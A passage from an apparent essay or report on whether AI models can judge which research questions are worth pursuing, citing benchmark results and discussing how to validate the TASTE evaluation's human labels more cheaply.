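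Models may be worse at judging which research questions are worth asking than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, asked models which papers would gather citations faster, and the leading models of 2025 did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed may be a poor measure of good research, since a paper can be popular for other reasons.

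The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Models now seem good at designing experiments for a given problem, but less good at choosing between problems. How much less is unclear, because most of the evidence on choosing depends on small groups of people or doubtful substitutes for quality. Running the projects in *TASTE* would give a firmer answer, but the computing for all 50 proposals would cost $3 million at the fellowship's full budget. Having researchers from other organisations score the same pairs would be much cheaper. If they also matched the labels about 77% of the time, the models' low scores would be much harder to attribute to the tastes of ten people.
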